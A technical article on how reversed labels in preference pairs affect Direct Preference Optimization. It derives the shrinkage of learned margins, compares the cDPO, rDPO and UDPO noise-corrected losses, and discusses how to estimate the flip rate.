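# Estimating label noise in preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization: methods, cost and alternatives

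## How reversed preference labels affect DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgements. Some of those judgements are wrong because the annotator, who may be a person or another language model, marked the worse response as better.

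### From a preference pair to the DPO loss

The unit of training data is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. To turn such labels into a training signal, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward r*, and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the difference between two scores:

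P*(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r*₁ − r*₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred with probability 0.5, and a response whose reward is higher by about 2.2 is preferred with probability 0.9. Under this model a label is a random draw even when nobody makes a mistake, so at P* = 0.9, one label in ten on average favours the response with the lower reward.

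The second ingredient is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began. Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution: the best policy (the model in training) multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. Rafailov and colleagues ran that formula backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the reward must equal β times the log of the ratio between policy and reference probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin:

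m = β [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))],

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The model's own estimate that the chosen response is better is σ(m), and the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m). At the start of training policy and reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. A positive margin means that training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

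### Bad text and bad labels

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of noise in the data, using film reviews as an example. Pointwise noise is text that is poor regardless of what it is paired with, such as a review full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise is an error in the label, which ranks an inferior review above a superior one, though both may be perfectly readable.

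The difference matters in practice because lowering DPO's β setting helps with pointwise noise, but it failed against pairwise noise in experiments by Wu and colleagues. When they put low-quality text into the reference model's fine-tuning data, a smaller β gave better results because it let the policy move further from a poor starting point. When they reversed 40% of the preference pairs, a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews performed well below the same model trained on correct labels, even at a lower β.

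The standard mathematical description of pairwise noise is the uniform-flip model. It assumes that each pair has a true label, which the recorded label reverses with probability ε. This flip rate is the same for every pair, regardless of its content or annotator. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) adopts this model and adds that one rate is enough, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and separate rates for "first response better" and "second response better" would mean nothing. The flip rate has to stay below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information.

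Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published figures and put the share of noisy pairs in alignment data at 20 to 40%. Such figures measure labeling error only indirectly, because they come from disagreement between annotators or between annotators and experts.

### What one reversed pair does to training

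The damage starts in the gradient. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

A training step moves against the gradient, making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m), which is close to 0 when the model already strongly ranks the pair as labeled and close to 1 when it strongly ranks the pair the other way. This weighting is sensible when labels are correct, because it focuses training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate.

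If the model has learned to order a pair correctly with a margin of 3, and the label is right, the weight is σ(−3) = 0.05 and the pair hardly affects training any more. Reversing the label swaps the chosen and rejected responses, so the margin becomes −3 and the weight is 0.95. The reversed pair therefore has about twenty times the weight of the correct one, and it trains the model towards the worse response. Liang and colleagues make the same point in general terms, writing that a wrong label gains influence where the model's ordering contradicts it.

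Correct labels outnumber reversed ones, which limits the harm. Suppose that many similar pairs share one margin, the better response is clear in all of them, and ε = 0.2, so there are four correct labels for each reversed one. At a margin of 3, the four correct pairs have a combined weight of 0.19, against 0.95 for the reversed pair, so the margin shrinks. The two sides balance when (1 − ε) σ(−m) = ε σ(m), which gives a margin of log 4, or about 1.4. DPO would therefore settle at a model probability of 0.8 that the better response is preferred, when the correct probability is 1.

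Theorem 3.2 of Liang and colleagues extends this to pairs on which opinion genuinely divides. Under uniform flips, the recorded label favours response 1 with probability P*(1 − ε) + (1 − P*)ε: either the true label favoured it and survived, or the true label opposed it and flipped. The DPO loss is a cross-entropy, so it is smallest when the model's probability matches that frequency. The learned probability is therefore

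P* + (1 − 2P*) ε,

which lies closer to 1/2 than P* does, by 2ε|P* − 1/2|.

If the better response is preferred with probability P* = 0.9 and a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels are reversed, the recorded label favours the better response in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of cases, a drop of 0.16. The margin shrinks proportionally more, because a probability of 0.9 requires a margin of 2.20 and a probability of 0.74 requires only 1.05. A policy that fits the noisy labels perfectly therefore separates the two responses by less than half the correct margin.

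The formula also shows that uniform flips don't change which response in a pair is preferred, as long as ε is below one half. They only move each preference probability closer to 1/2, shrinking its distance from 1/2 by the factor 1 − 2ε. With unlimited data, DPO would still rank the better response first, but the learned preference would be too weak. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their film-review experiment, where the policy moved away from the reference model more slowly in one pass through the data when 10% or 30% of the labels were reversed.

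Real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit individual wrong labels in addition to the average. The theorem does not cover this case, which is probably more harmful. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Without added flips, the model's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass through the data to 53.6% after two. With 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three.

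### How much quality DPO loses

The most quoted finding on the subject is that ten more percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by thirty points. It comes from an April 2024 study by Gao and colleagues, who used T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which was small for the time. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. T5-Large then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers paired at random. They labelled the pairs by gold score, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, ran DPO, and counted how often the gold model scored the new model's responses above those of the model before DPO. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue.

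The study found win-rate losses of 20 to 30 points only at noise rates above 40%. Below 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Liang and colleagues repeat the thirty-point figure without mentioning the high noise rate, which makes DPO sound more fragile than it was in the experiment. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time. Training made the model worse only at 50% noise, where the labels were random. By the study's estimate of real noise, most datasets fall below the range where win rate drops steeply, though the noisiest reach the edge of it.

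These figures and the theorem use different definitions of label noise. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy whenever it contradicts the gold reward. In the uniform-flip model of Liang and colleagues, ε includes only the reversals added to Bradley-Terry randomness. In the worked example above, ε is 20%, but 26% of the labels contradict the reward.

Gao and colleagues also tried some simple remedies. A higher β did not help in general, and more dropout (randomly switching off network units during training) made results worse. Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped when labelling errors depended on the rewards, with errors more likely when two responses were nearly equal in quality. It did not help against uniform flips, which affect clear and unclear pairs equally, so the share of wrong labels stays the same after filtering. The results somewhat overstate the benefit of filtering,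 because the confidence scores came from the gold reward model, which is unavailable outside an experiment.

Results were more uneven for larger models. Liang and colleagues randomly flipped labels in three datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for the two dialogue datasets (UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison), and with the dataset's preferred summaries for TL;DR.

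| Model | Training data | Win rate, no added flips | 20% added | 40% added | Points lost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 7.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 13.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 6.3 |
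| Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 21.6 |

Added flips reduced performance most on summarisation. Liang and colleagues suggest that it is the more objective task and therefore more sensitive to wrong labels. The datasets already contain errors, so the column without added flips is not a clean baseline. If a quarter of the labels are already reversed, flipping 20% at random corrects some of them and brings the total to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%, a rise of ten percentage points rather than twenty. Experiments of this design therefore tend to understate the effect of a given amount of extra noise.

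Two papers from 2026 report similar results. In *TUR-DPO*, plain DPO's win rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falls from 58.7% to 56.2%, 47.6% and 42.1% when 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels are flipped. The drop is only 2.5 points at 10%, but the next 10% of flips lowers the rate by another 8.6. *CompassDPO* describes plain DPO as highly sensitive to flips in safety data. Both papers propose a replacement for DPO, so plain DPO is the baseline their methods are meant to beat.

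### Why the same flip rate hurts some datasets more

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) offer an explanation, which the theorem and win rates do not, for why one dataset tolerates a flip rate that ruins another. They study a model after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than the fully converged optimum, and measure the share of new pairs it orders wrongly. In their analysis, prompts are represented by the model's internal vectors, which form two clusters, one for each correct answer. The amount of noise the model can tolerate depends on how tight the clusters are and how far apart they lie.

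If the clusters are tight and well separated and there are enough samples, the error stays near zero until the flip rate ε comes close to one half. The flip rate must stay below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs. For loosely clustered data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% multiplies that term by sixteen, and a further rise to 45% multiplies it by four again. This fits the steep end of the curve Gao and colleagues measured, although the two studies measure different things.

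Im and Li tested the prediction on sets of statements that Anthropic had written to probe model behaviour, chosen because they contain few errors to begin with. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of these sets with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy stayed steady up to a higher flip rate on the well-separated set than on the poorly separated one, where it soon began to fall almost linearly. Separation also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets further and tolerated more noise, while a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and tolerated the least noise.

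These tests measure only ordering on short, clear-cut questions, and a model can order pairs correctly while its margins are too small, as the theorem of Liang and colleagues implies. The results are weak evidence about the quality of long generated answers. They do suggest a check that takes little compute. Im and Li recommend measuring the separation with the chosen model at the start of training and using a noise-robust method if the separation is poor.

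Some of those methods correct the DPO loss using an assumed flip rate, ε, which the user supplies. Wu and colleagues object that explicitly estimating the noise takes a lot of computation and may still miss how real noise behaves. This raises the questions of whether a method needs the flip rate at all and how much work it takes to estimate it.

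## Correcting the loss with a known flip rate

If the flip rate ε is known and is the same for every pair (the uniform-flip model), there is more than one way to include it in the DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) averages the loss over a label and its reverse, while robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the part of the loss that flips are expected to add. At the same ε, cDPO limits margins and rDPO increases them. Both are related to a third formula, the exact probability of a noisy label, which a 2026 paper rederived as unbiased DPO (UDPO).

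### The exact likelihood of a noisy label

A recorded label is either a true label that survived or the reverse of one that flipped. If m is the margin of the pair as recorded, the model therefore gives the label the probability

(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m).

Maximum likelihood, the principle behind DPO itself, then gives the loss

L_exact = −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)].

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts from this loss. With unlimited data, the loss is minimized at the true preference probability. In the earlier example with P* = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, plain DPO learns σ(m) = 0.74. The exact likelihood instead fits 0.8σ(m) + 0.2σ(−m) to 0.74, which is possible only when σ(m) = 0.9.

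The loss also cannot exceed −log ε, which is 1.61 at ε = 0.2, however large the model's margin against the label. Plain DPO's loss has no upper bound and grows roughly linearly with that margin.

### cDPO: averaging over the label and its reverse

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the DPO paper, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss. Then

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m).

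cDPO uses label smoothing, a technique from image and text classification that gives the labeled class a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues connect it to the exact likelihood through Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. L_cDPO is therefore an upper bound on L_exact. The bound is tight only near m = 0. At ε = 0.2, the gap is 0.06 at a margin of 1 and 0.39 at a margin of 3.

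An identity makes the behaviour easier to see. Because σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), reversing a label adds exactly m to its loss: L(−m) = L(m) + m. Substituting this gives

L_cDPO = L(m) + εm.

cDPO is thus plain DPO plus a linear charge on the margin. The loss stops falling where σ(m) = 1 − ε, so every observed pair has a finite target margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.2 the target is 1.39. Above it, the gradient pushes the margin back down, even when the label is correct.

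A cap of this kind is useful against memorisation. A network flexible enough to fit a wrong label by itself has, under plain DPO, a reason to keep enlarging the wrong margin for as long as training lasts. Under cDPO the reason disappears at 1.39. Correct labels meet the same cap, though, and the cap does nothing to reverse the shrinkage that flips cause. It adds to it. Let m now be the margin in the true direction, and average the cDPO loss over the flips:

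(1 − ε)[L(m) + εm] + ε[L(−m) − εm] = L(m) + 2ε(1 − ε)m.

Under the same flips, plain DPO has an average loss of L(m) + εm. cDPO's average loss on noisy data equals the loss plain DPO would have at a flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε), which is 32% when the actual rate is 20%. At that actual rate, on a large group of similar pairs where the better response is always clear, plain DPO settles at a probability of 0.8 that the better response is preferred, and cDPO settles at 0.68. cDPO therefore moves the model further from the truth when there is enough data to average out the flips, and any benefit has to come from limiting overfitting.

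### rDPO: an unbiased estimate of the clean loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the exact likelihood and cDPO are both biased: averaged over the flips, neither equals the loss that clean labels would have given. This is true of both, but it matters much more for cDPO, since the exact likelihood still has its minimum at the correct probability. Their alternative changes the plus sign in cDPO to a minus and rescales:

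L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The proof that this loss is unbiased takes only a few lines. Let m be the margin in the true direction. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m). With probability ε the label has flipped, m changes sign, and the numerator is (1 − ε)L(−m) − εL(m). The average of the two is

(1 − ε)² L(m) − ε(1 − ε) L(−m) + ε(1 − ε) L(−m) − ε² L(m) = [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(m).

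The terms in L(−m) cancel, and the coefficient of L(m) is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by the denominator, which is also 1 − 2ε, leaves L(m), the clean DPO loss.

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues published the same construction in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, for binary classification (sorting items into two classes) with some wrong training labels. Nagarajan Natarajan is also an author of the rDPO paper. The 2013 version has a separate flip rate for each class, ρ₊ and ρ₋, and divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Setting the two rates equal gives rDPO's formula. Both papers assume known rates in their theory but tune them by cross-validation in their experiments.

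The identity L(−m) = L(m) + m simplifies this loss too:

L_rDPO = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds a term proportional to the margin to the DPO loss, while rDPO subtracts one whose coefficient grows steeply as ε nears one half. The two formulas look alike, and at least one paper has confused them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives cDPO's weighted sum, with its plus sign and no division, under the name rDPO. It then proves that its own method, γ-PO, approximates "rDPO" with a smoothing rate that varies from pair to pair, so the theorem as written is about cDPO. Before comparing published results for rDPO, it helps to check the sign between the two weighted loss terms in each paper.

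### One pair at a margin of 1

Suppose the model ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 1, and the flip rate ε is 0.2. The recorded margin m is then 1 if the label is correct and −1 if it is flipped. The averages in the table below use probabilities of 0.8 for a correct label and 0.2 for a flipped one. The weight columns give the gradient weight, which is σ(−m) in plain DPO. The last column gives the average push towards the better response, which is 0.8 times the weight on a correct label minus 0.2 times the weight on a flipped one.

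| Loss | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Average loss | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.069 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.448 | 1.018 | 0.562 | 0.185 | 0.326 | 0.082 |
| cDPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 | 0.069 | 0.531 | −0.051 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 | 0.602 | 1.064 | 0.269 |

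On clean labels, DPO would have a loss of 0.313 and a weight of 0.269. rDPO matches both on average, although its losses on the correct and flipped labels are each far from 0.313. The loss on the correct label is slightly negative, which is impossible for a true negative log-probability, so the rDPO loss for a single pair has no meaning on its own.

The push in cDPO's row is negative because the balance point at the effective rate of 32% is a margin of 0.75. Training therefore moves a model with a margin of 1 back down. Plain DPO still pushes upwards at a margin of 1, because its balance point is 1.39.

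Although rDPO is called robust, it gives every label more weight than DPO does, including suspicious ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that, whatever the margin, rDPO's weight is the DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), and cDPO's is the DPO weight minus ε. A flipped label therefore does more damage under rDPO than under DPO, with a weight of 1.064 instead of 0.731 in the example. rDPO still works because it adds the same constant to the weights of the correct labels, which are four times as numerous. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe the updates as more aggressive in both directions, but in the right direction on average.

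### A loss with no floor

A drawback of the added constant is that it stops the weight from fading towards zero on pairs the model has learned, as it does in plain DPO. rDPO's weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. The loss on every observed pair, including flipped ones, therefore keeps falling towards minus infinity as the recorded margin grows.

As long as many similar pairs share a margin, the flipped labels among them oppose the correct ones and the sum behaves. The cancellation depends on the flips turning up at close to their expected frequency. Let f be the share of labels in such a group that contradict the better response. The group's average rDPO loss works out as

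L(m) + m (f − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which has its minimum at a finite margin only if f is greater than ε. Take groups of ten pairs with P* = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. On average 2.6 of the ten labels contradict the better response, and a group with many more pairs would settle at the correct margin of 2.20. But in about half of all groups of ten, two or fewer labels do so, and the best margin is then infinite. Plain DPO runs off in this way only when none of the ten contradicts, which happens 5% of the time.

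The exact likelihood has its minimum at the same margin as rDPO in every such group, so it also drives the margin up without limit in the same cases. However, its gradient shrinks to zero as the margin grows, because the loss is bounded below. With one contradicting label in ten, rDPO's average gradient with respect to the margin instead levels off at a magnitude of 0.17. In the extreme case, a network can fit each pair separately, so each pair is its own group. If that pair's label is flipped, rDPO keeps training the model towards the worse response, with a gradient that does not vanish however large the margin becomes.

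The unbiasedness proof does not rule this out, because it holds for a policy fixed in advance, and a trained policy depends on the labels it was trained on. The 2013 lemma also covers only bounded losses, and the DPO loss is bounded only if the margins are. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a limit on the margins in their theory. In an actual run, that limit has to come from the number of training steps and the parameters that pairs share.

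The missing floor comes from combining the correction with DPO's logarithmic loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same recipe applies to other preference losses and to the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. One of these is IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, (m − 1/2)², and so aims for a margin of exactly 1/2. Reversing a label under this loss adds 2m, and the corrected loss has its minimum at

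m = 1 / (2(1 − 2ε)).

The correction raises the target from 0.5 to 0.83 at ε = 0.2, and no margin grows without bound. Another variant, SLiC, uses a hinge loss. Natarajan and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the corrected hinge loss is no longer convex, so it can have misleading local minima even for a simple linear model. They showed that the corrected loss stays convex if the original loss is convex and has the same curvature for a label and its reverse. DPO's logarithmic loss meets this condition, and the correction only adds a term linear in the margin. The corrected DPO loss is therefore convex in the margin, though for a neural network it is still not convex in the parameters.

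### Variance and the need for more data

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one if it varies a great deal. The two values that the rDPO loss can take for a pair differ by m/(1 − 2ε), so its variance over the flips is

ε(1 − ε) m² / (1 − 2ε)².

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues state the variance without the denominator because they analyze the loss before dividing it by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division does not change which policy is best, and it keeps the variance bounded when the margins are bounded. But it also multiplies the clean loss inside the estimate by 1 − 2ε, so the noise is no smaller relative to the signal. Plain DPO's loss has variance ε(1 − ε)m² under the same flips, so removing the bias multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

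| Flip rate ε | cDPO target margin | Constant added to rDPO's weight | Standard deviation of the rDPO loss at m = 1 | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 25 times |

The last column comes from the main theorem of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. It concerns the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy that rDPO learns from n pairs. With high probability this gap is at most of the order

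√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

Here d is the number of trained parameters, and κ is small when the supervised model's responses vary enough to reveal the effect of each parameter. The constant γ is the slope of the sigmoid σ at the largest margin the policy can produce. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for plain DPO on clean labels, which they believed to be the first of its kind. Flips multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). Because the error falls as 1/√n, making up for them takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

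The theorem has several conditions:

- Every label flips independently at one known rate below one half.
- The true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policies under consideration include the best one.
- Policy scores and parameters stay within fixed limits, which also limits the margins.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if every layer of the network but the last were frozen.
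- The supervised model's responses vary along every feature. If they do not, the data cannot determine some of the parameters.

A developer cannot use Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the parameter error to decide how many pairs to collect. DPO usually trains far more than the last layer, and their extension of the bound to neural networks contains a term that does not vanish however many pairs there are. The constants are also large. If margins can reach 5, 1/γ is about 150, and the number of pairs needed grows with its square. With billions of trained parameters and tens of thousands of pairs, √(d/n) alone is far above 1.

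The ratio between noisy and clean data is more believable, because the variance calculation gives the same factor without most of these assumptions. Im and Li's analysis of loosely clustered data also contains this factor, which limits what any correction with a known flip rate can do. At ε = 0.4, 10,000 noisy pairs carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, and rDPO does not recover what was lost. The theorem compares rDPO on noisy data with DPO on clean data, so it does not show that rDPO beats plain DPO on the same noisy pairs.

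### UDPO and the return of the exact likelihood

In July 2026 Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, introduced UDPO as a way to train on noisy pairs without a precise estimate of the noise rate. They begin with the policy that plain DPO would learn from noisy labels and work out how its margin depends on the margin of the policy that clean labels would give:

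e^(m_noisy) = (e^m + a) / (1 + a e^m), where a = ε/(1 − ε).

They put this expression into the DPO loss, so that training adjusts the clean margin m directly, and obtain

L_UDPO = −log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)].

Dividing out the exponentials turns this into −log[σ(m) + aσ(−m)], which is the exact likelihood minus the constant log(1 + a). Wang and colleagues drop this constant at the end of their proof because it has no effect on training. UDPO and the exact likelihood therefore have identical gradients, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down the same loss in 2024 but set it aside as biased. The two papers define "unbiased" differently. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues require the average loss to equal the clean loss, while Wang and colleagues require the best policy to be the clean one.

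*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes the family in the same terms. Its method gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the pair's label. If every pair has the weight 1 − ε, the result is the exact likelihood. cDPO is the Jensen upper bound of this likelihood, and rDPO is an unbiased correction of it.

What UDPO changes, compared with rDPO, is the treatment of labels that the model strongly contradicts. Its gradient weight is

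(1 − a) e^m / [(e^m + a)(e^m + 1)],

which fades to zero at both ends. It peaks at m = ½ log a, where it equals (1 − √a)/(1 + √a). With ε = 0.2 the peak is 0.33, at a margin of −0.69, so the pairs with the most influence are those that the model ranks slightly against their labels. On a pair that the model has learned correctly with a margin of 3, a flipped label has a weight of 0.95 in plain DPO and 1.29 in rDPO, but only 0.12 in UDPO. Four correct labels have a combined UDPO weight of 0.14, enough to keep the margin growing where plain DPO would shrink it.

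Fading reduces the weight of wrong labels, but also of correct ones that the model has not yet learned. If the model strongly prefers the wrong response in a pair, UDPO gives little weight to the label that would correct it. DPO training is partly protected against this because every margin starts at 0, where no weight has faded yet, and the majority of correct labels set the initial direction. The weight at that point is (1 − 2ε)/2, which is 0.3 at ε = 0.2 and 0.1 at ε = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO, so learning is slow at high assumed flip rates. Wang and colleagues therefore propose α-UDPO, which multiplies the loss by (1 + √a)/(1 − √a) to bring the peak weight back to 1. This factor is 3 at ε = 0.2 and almost 10 at ε = 0.4.

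UDPO still needs an assumed flip rate ε, which it sets through a parameter a, where ε = a/(1 + a). Wang and colleagues tune a like any other training setting. They argue that the rate need not be precise because the best policy is still the correct one if the assumed rate is at least as high as the true one, a property they call downward compatibility. They extend the argument to instance-dependent flips, provided the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest rate of any pair.

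The proof assumes that true preferences are certain, with P* = 1 for every pair. The correct margin is then infinite, so too strong a correction cannot overshoot it. When people disagree about which response is better, the correct margin is finite and too strong a correction can overshoot it. Suppose P* = 0.8 and 10% of labels flip, but the user assumes 20%. Recorded labels favour the better response 74% of the time, which UDPO fits with a preference probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8. This gives a margin of 2.20 instead of the correct 1.39.

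Wang and colleagues also write that rDPO lacks downward compatibility, but it has this property under their own assumption. With a true flip rate ε and an assumed rate ε̂, the average rDPO loss is L(m) + m(ε − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂). When ε̂ is too high, this loss always decreases as the margin m grows, so the best margin is again infinite. The two losses therefore have the same best policy in that case, but during training rDPO keeps pushing at full strength on pairs that the model has already learned, while UDPO does not.

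## Where the flip rate comes from, and what a wrong value does

cDPO, rDPO and UDPO all need a value for ε before training starts, and the rDPO paper contains no method for estimating one. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues instead tune the rate by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data.

They did this on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, a collection of dialogues in which people chose between two assistant replies. Its true flip rate is unknown. They trained GPT-2-large with rDPO at assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, measured how often each model's margins agreed with the labels in part of the test set, and kept 0.1. That was the lowest rate they tried, so the best rate may be lower, possibly 0, where rDPO is the same as plain DPO. They then used 0.1 for cDPO too, without testing other rates for it.

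Developers can also compare some labels with trusted ones, collect several labels per pair, or try to infer the flip rate from the training data. None of these methods easily distinguishes flipped labels from genuine differences of opinion.

### Sweeping over candidate values

The simplest score for a sweep is accuracy on held-out pairs. The held-out labels normally come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they contain flips too. Let A be the share of pairs that a model orders correctly. The model matches the recorded label either when it is right and the label survived or when it is wrong and the label flipped:

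noisy accuracy = (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)A.

With enough data, then, the same model scores higher on noisy labels as on clean ones. But the noise multiplies the accuracy gap between two models by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.3 a gap of one percentage point becomes 0.4 points. A model with 70% clean accuracy would score 58% on these labels, with a standard error of 1.1 points on 2,000 held-out pairs.

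Scoring both models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs they order differently affect the gap. If they differ on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the gap is 0.7 points, still larger than the gap. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 25,000 pairs, compared with 4,000 for clean labels. The ratio is 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor by which flips raise the number of training pairs rDPO needs.

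Accuracy also barely depends on the assumed rate, a problem that more held-out data does not solve. Accuracy measures only whether a margin has the right sign, while uniform flips and the corrections for them mainly change the size of margins. Luo and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced the language model with a linear model whose true weights were known. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, rDPO reduced the relative error of the fitted weights from 0.632 to 0.406. But the error in their direction, which determines how pairs are ordered, was 0.383 for both rDPO and plain DPO.

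A higher assumed flip rate also increases the variance of rDPO's loss, which can reduce accuracy when data is limited. A sweep that selects the rate by accuracy may therefore be biased towards low rates, whatever the true rate is. The 0.1 that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues selected is thus weak evidence about how many labels in the helpful-harmless data are wrong.

An experiment with a real language model gave similar results. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, flipped a known share of the labels, and gave rDPO the true rate. Plain DPO is rDPO with an assumed rate of 0, so the experiment compares two values of the assumed rate. At 20% flips, plain DPO had slightly higher accuracy on clean test labels, 64.8% against 64.2%. But rDPO had a higher win rate, 46.6% against 41.7%, when the responses were compared with those of a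 DPO model trained on the unflipped labels. The pattern was the same at 10% and 30% flips. The accuracy differences are small and a reward model judged the responses, but a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected the correct rate each time.

Log-loss, the average of −log σ(m) on held-out pairs, does respond to the size of margins. On noisy labels, however, it rewards the wrong size. Take pairs with P* = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, where the recorded label favours the better response 74% of the time:

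| Model's probability for the better response | Log-loss on noisy labels | Log-loss on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (plain DPO) | 0.573 | 0.406 |
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.677 | 0.325 |

Log-loss on noisy labels is lowest for the model that reproduces the noise, so choosing the assumed flip rate by that loss always gives 0 with enough data. Luo and colleagues avoided this in their simulation by holding out 20% of the comparisons, with clean labels, and tuning every method on them.

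The quality of the generated text is a better criterion. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the ROPO paper, chose settings by comparing each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. This needs a judge as well as a full training run for every candidate value. The paper tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for cDPO. At 0.5, a label and its reverse count equally and the target margin is 0, so this setting trains the model to ignore the labels.

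### Checking labels against trusted ones

A developer who has clean labels for some of the training pairs can estimate the flip rate without training a model, by counting how often the recorded label differs from the clean one. If the true rate is 20%, checking 400 pairs gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 10% from 20%, which an accuracy sweep on a few thousand noisy pairs often cannot do.

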